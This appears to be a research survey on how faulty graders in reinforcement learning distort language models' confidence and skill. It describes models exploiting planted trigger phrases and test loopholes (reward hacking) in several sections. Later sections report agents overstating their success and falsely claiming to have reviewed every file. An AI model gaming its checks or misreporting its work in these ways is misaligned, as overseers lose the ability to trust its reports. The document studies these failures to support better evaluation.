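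### Errors in one direction or both

Many graders err mostly in one direction. The table shows the best-paid report for three graders with error rates of 20%.

| True chance of being correct | False acceptance only | False rejection only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 26% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 90% | 92% | 72% | 74% |

Training against a grader whose only error is accepting some wrong work produces overconfidence about all work that isn't certain to be right. If *p* is the chance that the work is right and *a* is the chance that the grader accepts it when it is wrong, the excess confidence is *a*(1 − *p*). The excess is therefore largest for the work least likely to be right, where a warning would be most useful. For the top agent on SWE-bench Verified, results from strengthened tests implied that the original tests passed about 44% of its wrong patches. If every wrong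 patch had that chance of passing and no correct patch failed, reporting about 50% confidence would earn the best expected score for a patch with a 10% chance of being correct.

If a grader's only error is rejecting correct work, π is (1 − *b*)*p*, so the model learns to understate its chance of being right by an amount proportional to that chance. With the mathematics checkers that rejected 14% of right answers and accepted almost no wrong ones, a model with a 90% chance of being right would learn to report 77%. Such underconfidence wastes reviewers' time but is less dangerous than overconfidence.

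When both errors are equally common, reported confidence moves towards 50%. Olmin and Lindsten prove that this kind of noise doesn't change which answer looks most likely, so a model can stay accurate but become poorly calibrated. In a small demonstration, they trained a neural network to separate two groups of points, with and without flipping 20% of the labels. Its accuracy on clean data was 98.4% with the flipped labels and 99.2% without them, but the flipped labels made its predictions much less certain.

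Thresholds for acting on the confidence have to change too. Menon and colleagues show that when the grader is equally likely to err on correct and incorrect patches, only a 50% threshold can stay the same. If 20% of verdicts are flipped at random, someone who wants patches with at least a 90% chance of being correct should accept those reported at 74% or more.

In all three cases, better work still gets higher confidence, so an ideal learner's confidence, measured against the truth, would have the same AUROC as with a perfect grader. The grader's errors damage calibration, which is easier to repair than ranking, but repairing it requires knowing *a* and *b*.

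Researchers have proposed classifier scores that keep the best report the same whether or not the verdicts contain errors. Olmin and Lindsten prove that such scores are never strictly proper, so they can't be relied on to teach true probabilities. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is a simple example. If the grader passes wrong answers and fails right ones at the same rate, and that rate is below 50%, its errors don't change the best report under this score. But that report is 100% for any answer more likely right than wrong, and 0% for any answer more likely wrong than right.

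### What experiments have measured

These results are derived mathematically for a learner that finds exactly the report with the highest expected reward. No published experiment seems to have trained a language model's stated confidence against a grader with known error rates and then compared that confidence with whether the answers were actually correct. The studies of calibration rewards for code, for example, evaluated the trained models with the same kind of tests used in training.

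The closest measurement is in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which reports how having some wrong training labels affected the confidence of a classifier that chooses among several options. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the other options in the first three noisy runs, and came from mixing up pairs of similar options in the last.

| Wrong labels | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Expected calibration error |
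|---|---|---|
| None | +6.6 points | 7.0% |
| 10%, spread evenly | −4.6 points | 6.4% |
| 20%, spread evenly | −12.3 points | 13.1% |
| 40%, spread evenly | −24.3 points | 24.4% |
| 20%, between similar options | −7.2 points | 8.9% |

The classifier went from overconfident to underconfident in every noisy run. Theory predicts a shift in this direction for a classifier that is usually right, because evenly spread label errors pull high probabilities down. With 10% wrong labels, calibration error was slightly lower than with none, because the noise had more than cancelled the classifier's original overconfidence. Similarly, if a grader rejects correct work, an overconfident agent's calibration might look better because of the grader's mistakes.

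The evidence is limited because each noisy setting had only one run. The training procedure also used some of the same faulty labels to adjust the final probabilities, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take mathematics problems with reliable answers, flip 20% of the "incorrect" verdicts and 5% of the "correct" ones, train a model with the combined reward, and compare its confidence with the original verdicts. An ideal learner's reported confidence would rise in a straight line from 20% to 95% as the chance that its answer was correct rose from 0% to 100%. A real model would probably follow the line only loosely. If it reports only 80% or 90%, a shift of a few points may not show up.

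### Perfect calibration to faulty tests

Suppose the agent submits 1,000 patches that each have a 10% chance of being correct, and it states 27.5% confidence for all of them. The suite with *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05 passes about 275. Measured against the test results, the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But only about 100 of the patches are correct, so the true error is 0.175. Checking another million patches against the same suite would reduce sampling error but would not reveal this miscalibration.

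An honest agent that stated 10% for every patch would look worse. Scored against the tests, it would appear badly underconfident, and a developer might "correct" its numbers upwards.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, measured the effect of such corrections on ordinary classifiers. They trained several kinds of classifier on four datasets and simulated annotators who labelled further examples with known kinds of error. They adjusted the classifiers' probabilities to match the annotators' average labels, then checked the result against the original labels. The figures below are for the simplest method, which sorts predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with its bin's average label.

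| Dataset | Calibration error before adjustment | After adjusting to the faulty labels | After correcting for the annotators' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| CreditDefault | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| HMDA | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| MEPS | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

On three of the four datasets, adjusting the classifier to faulty labels made its calibration worse than leaving it alone. Two other adjustment methods made calibration worse on all four.

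Hanada and Futami then used real human mistakes. A model had estimated the probability that each picture showed an animal rather than a vehicle, and they adjusted these probabilities to fit labels that three people had given each picture. Calibration error fell from 0.028 to 0.005 when measured against those labels but rose when measured against the dataset's original labels, so someone with only the three people's labels would have counted the adjustment as a success.

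*LWCal* (2026) also finds that standard methods of adjusting probabilities become unreliable when the labels are wrong. To correct for this, it gives less weight to labels that contradict the classifier's own scores. This makes sense if the scores are already fairly good, but with an overconfident coding agent it would discount many of the failures that ought to lower the agent's confidence.

The correction curve almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error in predicting the results of SWE-bench Pro's tests. Because those tests are often faulty, this doesn't show how well the corrected numbers predict whether a patch is right.

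### What an agent can claim after a pass

Agents often run the tests before they report to the user. A pass is evidence that the patch is correct, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{(1 - b)p}{a + (1 - a - b)p}$$

If the tests pass 20% of incorrect patches (*a* = 0.20) and fail 5% of correct ones (*b* = 0.05), a patch that had a 50% chance of being correct before the tests has an 83% chance (0.475/0.575) after passing them.

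| Chance of being correct before the tests | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% |

Correct patches pass 95% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by 4.75. That raises even odds to nearly five to one, but it raises odds of one to nine only to about one to two, so in that case the patch is still more likely wrong than right.

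So the same passing result can justify different claims. "The tests pass" is true in every row, but "the bug is fixed" is a reasonable summary only when the patch is very likely to be correct, as with the easy patch at 98% but not the hard one. An agent can say that the suite passed and then give its probability that the patch is correct, which should depend on how hard the task was and how much the suite tends to miss. A failure is also inconclusive, because a patch that looked 90% likely to be right before testing still has a 36% chance of being right after this suite rejects it.

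A calibration reward won't teach an agent these numbers if the agent has already seen the verdict that determines its score. Liu and Chen (2018) note in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, a paper on rewarding forecasters, that once people know the outcome, they do best by repeating it. An agent that watches its patch pass and is then scored on that pass does best by stating 100%, whether its chance of being correct is 98% or 35%. To avoid this, the developer has to score the agent's confidence against a check whose result it hasn't seen.

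### Correcting the verdict

If the error rates are known, there is a simple way to remove the bias. Let *r* be the grader's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and replace it with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, a pass becomes 0.80/0.75 = 1.067 and a failure becomes −0.20/0.75 = −0.267. Both values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but they have the right averages. Correct work passes 95% of the time, so its average is 0.95 × 1.067 − 0.05 × 0.267 = 1. Wrong work passes 20% of the time, so its average is 0.20 × 1.067 − 0.80 × 0.267 = 0. Work with a chance *p* of being correct therefore has an average corrected verdict of *p*.

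The expected squared difference between the confidence *q* and the corrected verdict is then (*q* − *p*)² plus the variance of the corrected verdict. That variance doesn't depend on *q*, so the best report is again *p*.

The idea comes from research on training classifiers with wrong labels. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied it to the pass-or-fail reward in reinforcement learning. (GRPO, a method used by DeepSeek, compares each attempt with its group.) They trained a small model on school mathematics problems and flipped verdicts at rates of *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.30. The model's accuracy was 65.9% without the correction, 70.6% with it, and 74.3% when the verdicts were right. They didn't train or measure stated confidence.

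El Mansouri and colleagues also found that GRPO can cancel the correction, because it subtracts each group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes any shift or rescaling of the verdicts. They therefore dropped the division or replaced the divisor with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. A calibration reward keeps more of the correction, because the corrected verdict is multiplied by a confidence that varies between attempts, but the division would still distort it.

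Work on forecasting uses the same correction. Liu and Chen's method scores forecasters when the only available outcome is a noisy version of the truth. It combines the scores a forecast would have received for each of the two outcomes, with weights $\hat{r}$ and 1 − $\hat{r}$. On average, the result equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that collects confidence scores for scientific claims. The project uses this method because it is usually not known whether the claims are true when the forecasters are paid.

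*Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) contrasts that approach with a simpler one, which puts an unbiased estimate of the outcome directly into an ordinary score. Both make the true probability the best report, so either works for a forecaster predicting rain. But a model also produces the work it is judging, and the choice matters for the combined reward.

When the verdict *r* is 1 or 0, the combined reward *r* − (*q* − *r*)² equals 2*qr* − *q*², because *r*² = *r*. The two forms are no longer equal for the corrected verdict $\hat{r}$. Putting $\hat{r}$ into 2*qr* − *q*² gives an expected reward of *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², exactly as with a perfect grader. Putting it into the original form still makes *p* the best report but changes the incentive to be correct. If the checker rejects 14% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, a model that tries to answer correctly and reports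 its true chance *p* of being right would earn *p*² − 0.163*p* on average. This is negative when *p* is below 16%, so on problems that hard the model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns 0.

The correction also makes the feedback noisier. The variance of the corrected verdict is π(1 − π)/(1 − *a* − *b*)². For a patch with a 50% chance of being correct, this is 0.43, compared with 0.25 for a perfect verdict. For a patch with a 10% chance, it is 0.35, compared with 0.09, so a developer would need about four times as many attempts to estimate the success rate as precisely as with perfect verdicts. If *a* were 40% and *b* were 50%, a pass would count as 6 and a failure as −4, and the variance at a 50% chance would be about 100 times that of a perfect verdict.

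Finally, someone has to measure the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 1,494 examples, a fifth of their training data, and corrupted the correct answers in half of them. They counted how often the grader accepted the corrupted answers and rejected the intact ones. With this many examples, their estimate of the factor 1 − *a* − *b* for one grader was guaranteed only to within about 18%, at 95% confidence. The guarantee also covers only artificial mistakes, but *a* has to describe the mistakes the model really makes.

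Hanada and Futami estimate the rates without knowing any true answers, using the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators. Liu and Chen do much the same with forecasters. Both methods assume that the annotators err independently, given the true answer. Two test suites written from the same vague bug report are likely to omit the same cases, and their agreement would make both look more accurate than they are.

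### When error rates vary

A single pair of error rates is an average across tasks. Suppose every patch has a 10% chance of being correct. Half of an agent's tasks come from projects whose tests pass 40% of wrong patches, and half from projects whose tests pass none, with *b* = 5% throughout. The average *a* is 20%, so the developer uses the same correction as before.

| | Chance of a pass | Report learned without correction | Report learned with the average correction |
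|---|---|---|---|
| Projects with lax tests | 45.5% | 45.5% | 34% |
| Projects with strict tests | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0% |
| All projects, if the agent can't tell them apart | 27.5% | 27.5% | 10% |

The average correction works if the agent can't tell the projects apart. If it can, perhaps because the lax projects have few tests of any kind, it learns to state 34% in one and 0% in the other for equally good work. (The average corrected verdict on the strict projects is −0.14, and 0% is the closest the agent can get.)

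Discrimination also suffers. A patch with a 40% chance of being correct on a strict project passes 38% of the time, so it gets lower confidence than a patch with a 10% chance of being correct on a lax one. The average correction doesn't change that order. Menon and colleagues prove that the order can survive varying error rates if, among other conditions, errors are most common in cases that are about as likely to be correct as incorrect. A lax test suite doesn't meet that condition, because it can pass patches that have almost no chance of being correct.

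Using each task's own rates would in principle solve this, since the correction formula still holds for each task, but those rates are rarely available. El Mansouri and colleagues used a single pair of rates for all their problems and left finer estimates to future work.

There is good evidence that error rates vary between problems. Besides the judge whose errors changed with problem difficulty and model strength, Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem had a correlation of 0.53, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. They also describe an experiment that replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. In that experiment, a correction for noisy verdicts failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question.

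Rates can vary just as much between solutions to the same task. Unless its tests are flaky, a suite gives the same result every time it runs the same program. The function that removes duplicates before sorting will always pass a suite whose test lists contain no duplicates, so the false acceptance rate for that program is 100%, whatever the average over all wrong programs. If the agent overlooks the bug, the average may still describe its situation well enough. But if it notices the bug and knows what the tests contain, it knows that the program is wrong and will pass anyway. Reporting 100% confidence then scores best, with or without a correction based on average rates.

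## Errors that a model can learn to exploit

A grader that passes 20% of wrong work can make different kinds of errors. If its errors are random, it may pass a wrong program on one run and fail the same program on the next. A test suite with a gap makes a fixed error. It passes the same wrong program every time, like the sorting function that drops duplicates, but a model can exploit the gap only on that task. A judging model may make a triggered error, passing any answer to any question if the answer has a certain feature, such as a particular opening phrase.

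A model can't learn to cause a random error. It can exploit a fixed error by writing the particular wrong program that gets rewarded, and it can exploit a triggered error on every task by learning a single habit. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. They argue that structure determines whether training slows down, stalls or collapses, and that the rate determines how much damage results in each case. The experiments mostly support this, although in some the rate also determines the outcome.

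### Random errors

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses random errors with a single quantity, J = 1 − *a* − *b*, the pass rate of correct work minus the pass rate of wrong work. A perfect grader has a J of 1 and a coin flip has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong work passes more often than correct work.

In a very large group, DeepSeek's method gives correct attempts an average score J/σ higher than wrong ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's verdicts. Let *p* be the probability that the model solves a given problem and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one way of being right and one of being wrong, *p* changes at the rate

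$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[p(1-p)]^2$$

J is the only quantity on the right-hand side that can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of training. When J is positive, the model gets better at the problem. When J is zero, accuracy drifts with no consistent direction. When J is negative, training makes the model worse until it always fails.

According to this analysis, accuracy eventually reaches 100% whenever J is positive, and errors only make it take longer. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and then flipped some verdicts at random. The table shows accuracy on 594 new problems, averaged over five runs. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of them.

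| J | False acceptance (*a*) | False rejection (*b*) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

As predicted, the sign of J mattered. Lowering it from 0 to −0.1 eliminated nearly all of the model's ability. The claim that errors only slow training has less support, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind. It is unclear whether they would have caught up with more training.

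The two rows with a J of 0.3 differ by 1.4 points, so false acceptances did a little more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues connect this to a result about the late stages of training, but that result points the other way: it says that learning finishes faster when there are no false rejections. The early stages explain the difference better. At an accuracy of 12.8%, J/σ is about 1.6 when all the errors are false rejections and 0.7 when they are all false acceptances. A pass is rare in the first case and so counts for more. (In groups of eight, as used here, the difference is smaller.)

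Rad and colleagues ran their experiments without the penalty that DeepSeek uses to limit drift from an earlier copy of the model, but their analysis shows that adding it changes the conclusion. Accuracy then settles at the point where the penalty balances the reward. With a lower J, it settles closer to the earlier copy's accuracy, and extra training can't make up the difference.

Other studies that Gupta and Joshi collected fit the theory less well. In one, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions (a J of 0.2), compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped (a J of 0.4), though the theory predicts that this should just slow learning. In another study, flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the verdicts of whole groups at rates of up to 15% lowered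 them by less than 2. J doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of flipping.

Completely random rewards, which have a J of 0, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama models or made them worse. One explanation is that training amplified a style of reasoning that the Qwen model already tended to use. Another is that the model had memorised the problems, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from the first 60% of the text. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the model's earlier training evidently matters as well as J.

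For stated confidence, random errors are the simplest to deal with. A model can't tell which of its attempts a random error will affect, so the best it can do is report the average chance of a pass. The only error left in its confidence is then the one described by the formula for π.

### Errors fixed for a given program

A test suite that isn't flaky makes the same errors every time, so they don't average out over many attempts. Zhang measured the effect of these errors by training a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 MBPP problems in two ways that differed only in the tests a program had to pass to earn its reward. One version used the original tests, and the other used the much larger set of extended tests. Zhang trained each version five times with different random seeds, for 400 steps per run, and fixed the main comparison in advance. Zhang then used the extended tests to score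 all the models on 292 problems they hadn't trained on.

The models trained on the original tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training, but on new problems they scored 0.20 points lower than the models trained on the extended tests. The 90% interval for that gap runs from 0.42 points in their favour to 0.74 points against them, so any loss was probably well below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set beforehand as the limit of what was tolerable. The weak tests therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming the models' skill, which is the best evidence that a faulty suite need not ruin training.

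The result is less reassuring because the training's benefit was small. Both versions improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 or 1.7 points on HumanEval+. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it.

Zhang also checked whether the models were learning to exploit gaps in the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, which is no clear change. The weak tests had accepted mistakes the models already made, rather than new ones learned in training. For nine of the eleven recurring errors that Zhang checked, the same wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs from untrained models.

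In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extended tests, so the reward in those groups reinforced only programs that were probably wrong. This had little effect, perhaps partly because the models had few chances to learn from it. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 attempts per run in groups of eight, so each problem came up only about three times. A wrong program that passed because of a gap in one problem's tests therefore had only about three opportunities to be reinforced, and it was no use on other problems.

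New runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth. Even these runs included only about six visits per problem, and for one of the two models they would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about large models that train for much longer on tasks that allow many different mistakes.

Fixed errors can harm a model's skill if there are enough of them. In the study from Gupta and Joshi's survey that used a model's own wrong answers as references, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when a tenth of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

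### Errors that a model can trigger

A trigger works on every problem, so the model gets far more practice with it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in an otherwise exact answer checker. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each version of the checker, then tested them on 500 new sums.

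| Checker used in training | Qwen, correct | OLMo, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
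| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors at a rate of 50% lowered Qwen's score by a few points, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the errors were false rejections. False acceptances triggered by a specific string did much more damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum properly. Every such answer passed, so the reward no longer favoured correct ones, and accuracy levelled off. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write a program that was never run and make up its output, and their arithmetic collapsed.

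To find out what separates these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues used about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one per training run. They recorded how often the untrained model used each phrase and the phrase's "conditional advantage", meaning whether answers containing it were better or worse than other answers to the same question, according to the exact checker. "To the result" appeared in 12.1% of the untrained model's answers and tended to accompany correct ones. With it as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common but tended to accompany wrong answers, in which the model was repeating its instructions, and accuracy ended at 2%. "Let me verify" also tended to accompany wrong answers but was rarer, at 5.9%. The model never learned to exploit it, and accuracy reached 89%.

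The initial error rate can be a very poor guide to these results. In one version, the checker failed every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo happened to find a way to confuse the language detector, and both still learned arithmetic, after a delay. Conversely, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those that were too high, or only those that were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass but lowered final accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because the one-sided checker taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

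But once a trigger exists, its reliability matters a great deal. When "python" triggered a pass only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. At 80%, they learned much more slowly but didn't fully collapse. This makes sense because a correct answer always passes, so learning to add yields more reward than using an unreliable trigger. A model must also find the trigger to exploit it. An instruction-trained version of Qwen never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it.

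The main results held up across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The task is artificial, however, and the researchers chose the triggers themselves.

Judging models can have exploitable flaws that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a model was trained on mathematics problems using a judge's yes-or-no verdicts as feedback. Accuracy collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned, within about 170 steps, to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. Accuracy didn't collapse in the other five runs, so whether a model discovers such a flaw depends partly on chance.

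### What a calibration reward would teach

None of these experiments trained the model's stated confidence, so the effect on self-assessment is an inference. A model that has learned a reliable trigger, like one that has learned that its tests will miss a bug, is right to predict a pass, so a calibration reward is highest when it reports close to 100% confidence.

If every answer from the Qwen model trained with the "Certainly" trigger contained the word, all of them would pass, and about 64% would be correct. Under the combined reward, reporting 100% confidence would earn 1 each time, while honestly reporting 64% would earn 0.87. Constant 100% confidence would be perfectly calibrated to the grader's verdicts, but its calibration error against the truth would be 0.36, and its AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer gets the same number. The calibration error would be about 0.99 for the model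 trained with "python", which is right less than 1% of the time.

A trigger also makes all work equally likely to pass, so the results no longer distinguish correct work from incorrect work, as they still do when errors are random. The correction for known error rates fails too, because *a* approaches 100% and 1 − *a* − *b* approaches zero as the model uses the trigger more often. A correction based on rates that a developer measured before training would be badly wrong by the end.

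The calibration reward might even make triggers more attractive. If the chance of a pass is π, the best expected reward is π², so raising that chance from 50% to 100% adds 0.75, while a pass-or-fail reward adds only 0.50. The combined reward therefore gives a stronger incentive to make a pass certain, and a trigger is an easy way to do that.

A model that exploits errors in its tests may detect that its work is wrong. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. The model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

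During training, the researchers repeatedly showed the model a fixed set of wrong solutions that exploited the loopholes, and used language models to classify its reasoning about them. In its reasoning at step 40, the model treated 82% of the solutions as correct. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. Over the same period, it got better at predicting what the tests would accept. Judging whether a solution is correct and predicting whether it will pass were related abilities, but the model could be good at one without the other.

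This supports the inference, because the model had learned to recognise wrong work that would pass anyway. But it also complicates the inference, because such a model knows enough to assess its own work honestly. Under a calibration reward scored against the incomplete tests, the model could write in its reasoning that a program doesn't solve the problem and still report 100% confidence.

Beigi and colleagues also found that the model retained what it had learned about exploiting loopholes after it had mostly stopped doing so. When they switched the reward to the complete tests, the share of attempts that exploited a loophole fell from 40% to 3%. When they restored the incomplete tests, the share returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

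Developers can't rely on the training record to reveal the problem. Suppose a model's pass rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the share of passing work that is wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has risen, but correct work has fallen from 54% of attempts to 48%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that correctness falls whenever the growing share of wrong work among the passes outweighs the gain from passing more often. This shift can also reinforce itself, because wrong work receives more of the reward as it makes up more of the passes.

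The paper then proves that no monitor can detect the wrongly accepted work from only the grader's verdicts and the model's outputs and weights, because these would be the same if every passing answer were correct. For the same reason, scoring a model's confidence against those verdicts adds no information about which passes are wrong. That information has to come from another source, such as a person or another model that reads the code.

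Zhang's experiment suggests that ordinary weak tests would distort a model's confidence much less than a trigger would. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones made up 8.8% of all attempts, and about half of these were really wrong. A model perfectly calibrated to the original tests would therefore be overconfident by about four percentage points on average, if those tests rejected no correct programs. Among programs that passed, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words barely distinguished wrong programs from correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.54, and training hardly changed this. The wrong programs look like honest mistakes, although the reward in that experiment didn't depend on reported confidence.

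Stronger models could spot the small models' mistakes but were much worse at spotting their own. Among passing programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro separated wrong from correct ones with an AUROC of about 0.9 when small models had written them and 0.62 when it had written them itself. Another strong model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 0.79 and 0.64. The gap isn't necessarily a bias towards their own work, because the two sets of programs differed and neither model did clearly better on the other's programs than on its own.

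The errors are also less evenly spread than the average of four points suggests. On the 77 training problems where the original tests had measurable gaps, 46% of the rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2% on the rest. A model that learned to recognise those problems would be most overconfident on them.

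## How unclear verification can teach false claims of success

The agents people use at work also overstate their success. This may be because part of their training rewarded work that looked finished, since the grader couldn't check whether it was, but outsiders can rarely see which graders were used in training.

### Confidence before and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues measured overconfidence on SWE-bench Pro by asking copies of the model for estimates at several points. One copy read the task and the project before any work began. Another reviewed the finished patch. A further copy reviewed the same patch but was told to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving its estimate. None of them could run the tests.

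| Model | Patches that passed | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Nearly all the large mistakes were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for passing patches were below 30%.

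Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell good work from bad. For all three models, AUROC was slightly lower for estimates made after the work than for those made before it, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The copy that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, citing uncertainty about the browser engine's name for the setting. The copy that saw the finished patch judged the logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

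Estimates made during the work were no more informative. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate. It fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in attempts that failed.

Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped more. One patch was supposed to make a library catalogue show an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave the identifier out and gave it 25%. The patch did turn out to be wrong. The bug-finding reviews cost about twice as much as ordinary ones ($0.52 each against $0.23).

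For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered estimates almost equally on passing patches (11 points) and failing ones (12 points). A correction curve can do that with less compute. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on passing patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16, which suggests that those two models found real faults. But there were so few passing patches that chance could also explain the difference.

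The benchmark's broken tests can't explain all of this overestimation. Adding 30 points to each pass rate to allow for them gives upper limits of 65%, 52% and 57%, which are still below the estimates made after ordinary review. However, Claude's estimate is only four points above its limit, and about one in seven random samples of 100 tasks would contain 35 or more broken ones, enough to close that gap.

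However, these limits are too high, because they treat every broken task as a wrongly rejected patch. In 4% to 9% of the benchmark's tasks the main fault was lax tests, so about 25 points is a more realistic maximum. The limits matter most for the estimates the models made after looking for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's 61% and Claude's 47% are both below their upper limits, so those two models may not have been overconfident when asked to find faults, but Gemini still was.

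These reviewers saw the patch in a new conversation. An agent reporting on its own work is usually still in the conversation where it did the work, and *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models judge more leniently there. When models rated patches for the original SWE-bench in a new conversation, their ratings separated passing from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99, though those tasks are easier than SWE-bench Pro's and models may remember some of the official fixes. The AUROC was 0.92 when the model rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response.

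Models gave the lenient ratings mainly to incorrect patches. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch did not by itself make its ratings lenient, so the leniency seems to come from where the patch appears in the conversation rather than from the model's belief that it wrote the patch. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency.

### Reports that contradict the record

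Most users read an agent's final report and never ask it for a probability. The report may include claims that the agent reviewed every file or fixed the bug. Claims about what the agent did are easier to check than claims about whether the work is correct, because the agent's software records every file it opens and every command it runs.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used those records to build OverclaimBench, which has five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompts asked for a report on what the review had covered and put no pressure on the agent to lie.

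Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs. A file counted as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's records. A judging model then compared the report with the list of untouched files. Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, so they could see what the incomplete reviews missed.

| Review and report | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
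|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Incomplete, and the report admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
| Incomplete, and the report didn't mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Incomplete, and the report claimed a full review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80% were misleading because the report either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Reviews that disclosed a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew to look further.

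The test for an overclaim was lenient, since an agent could truthfully pass after reading one line of each file. But Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, with large file collections and defects spread across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce overclaims. The percentages therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to agents' work in general.

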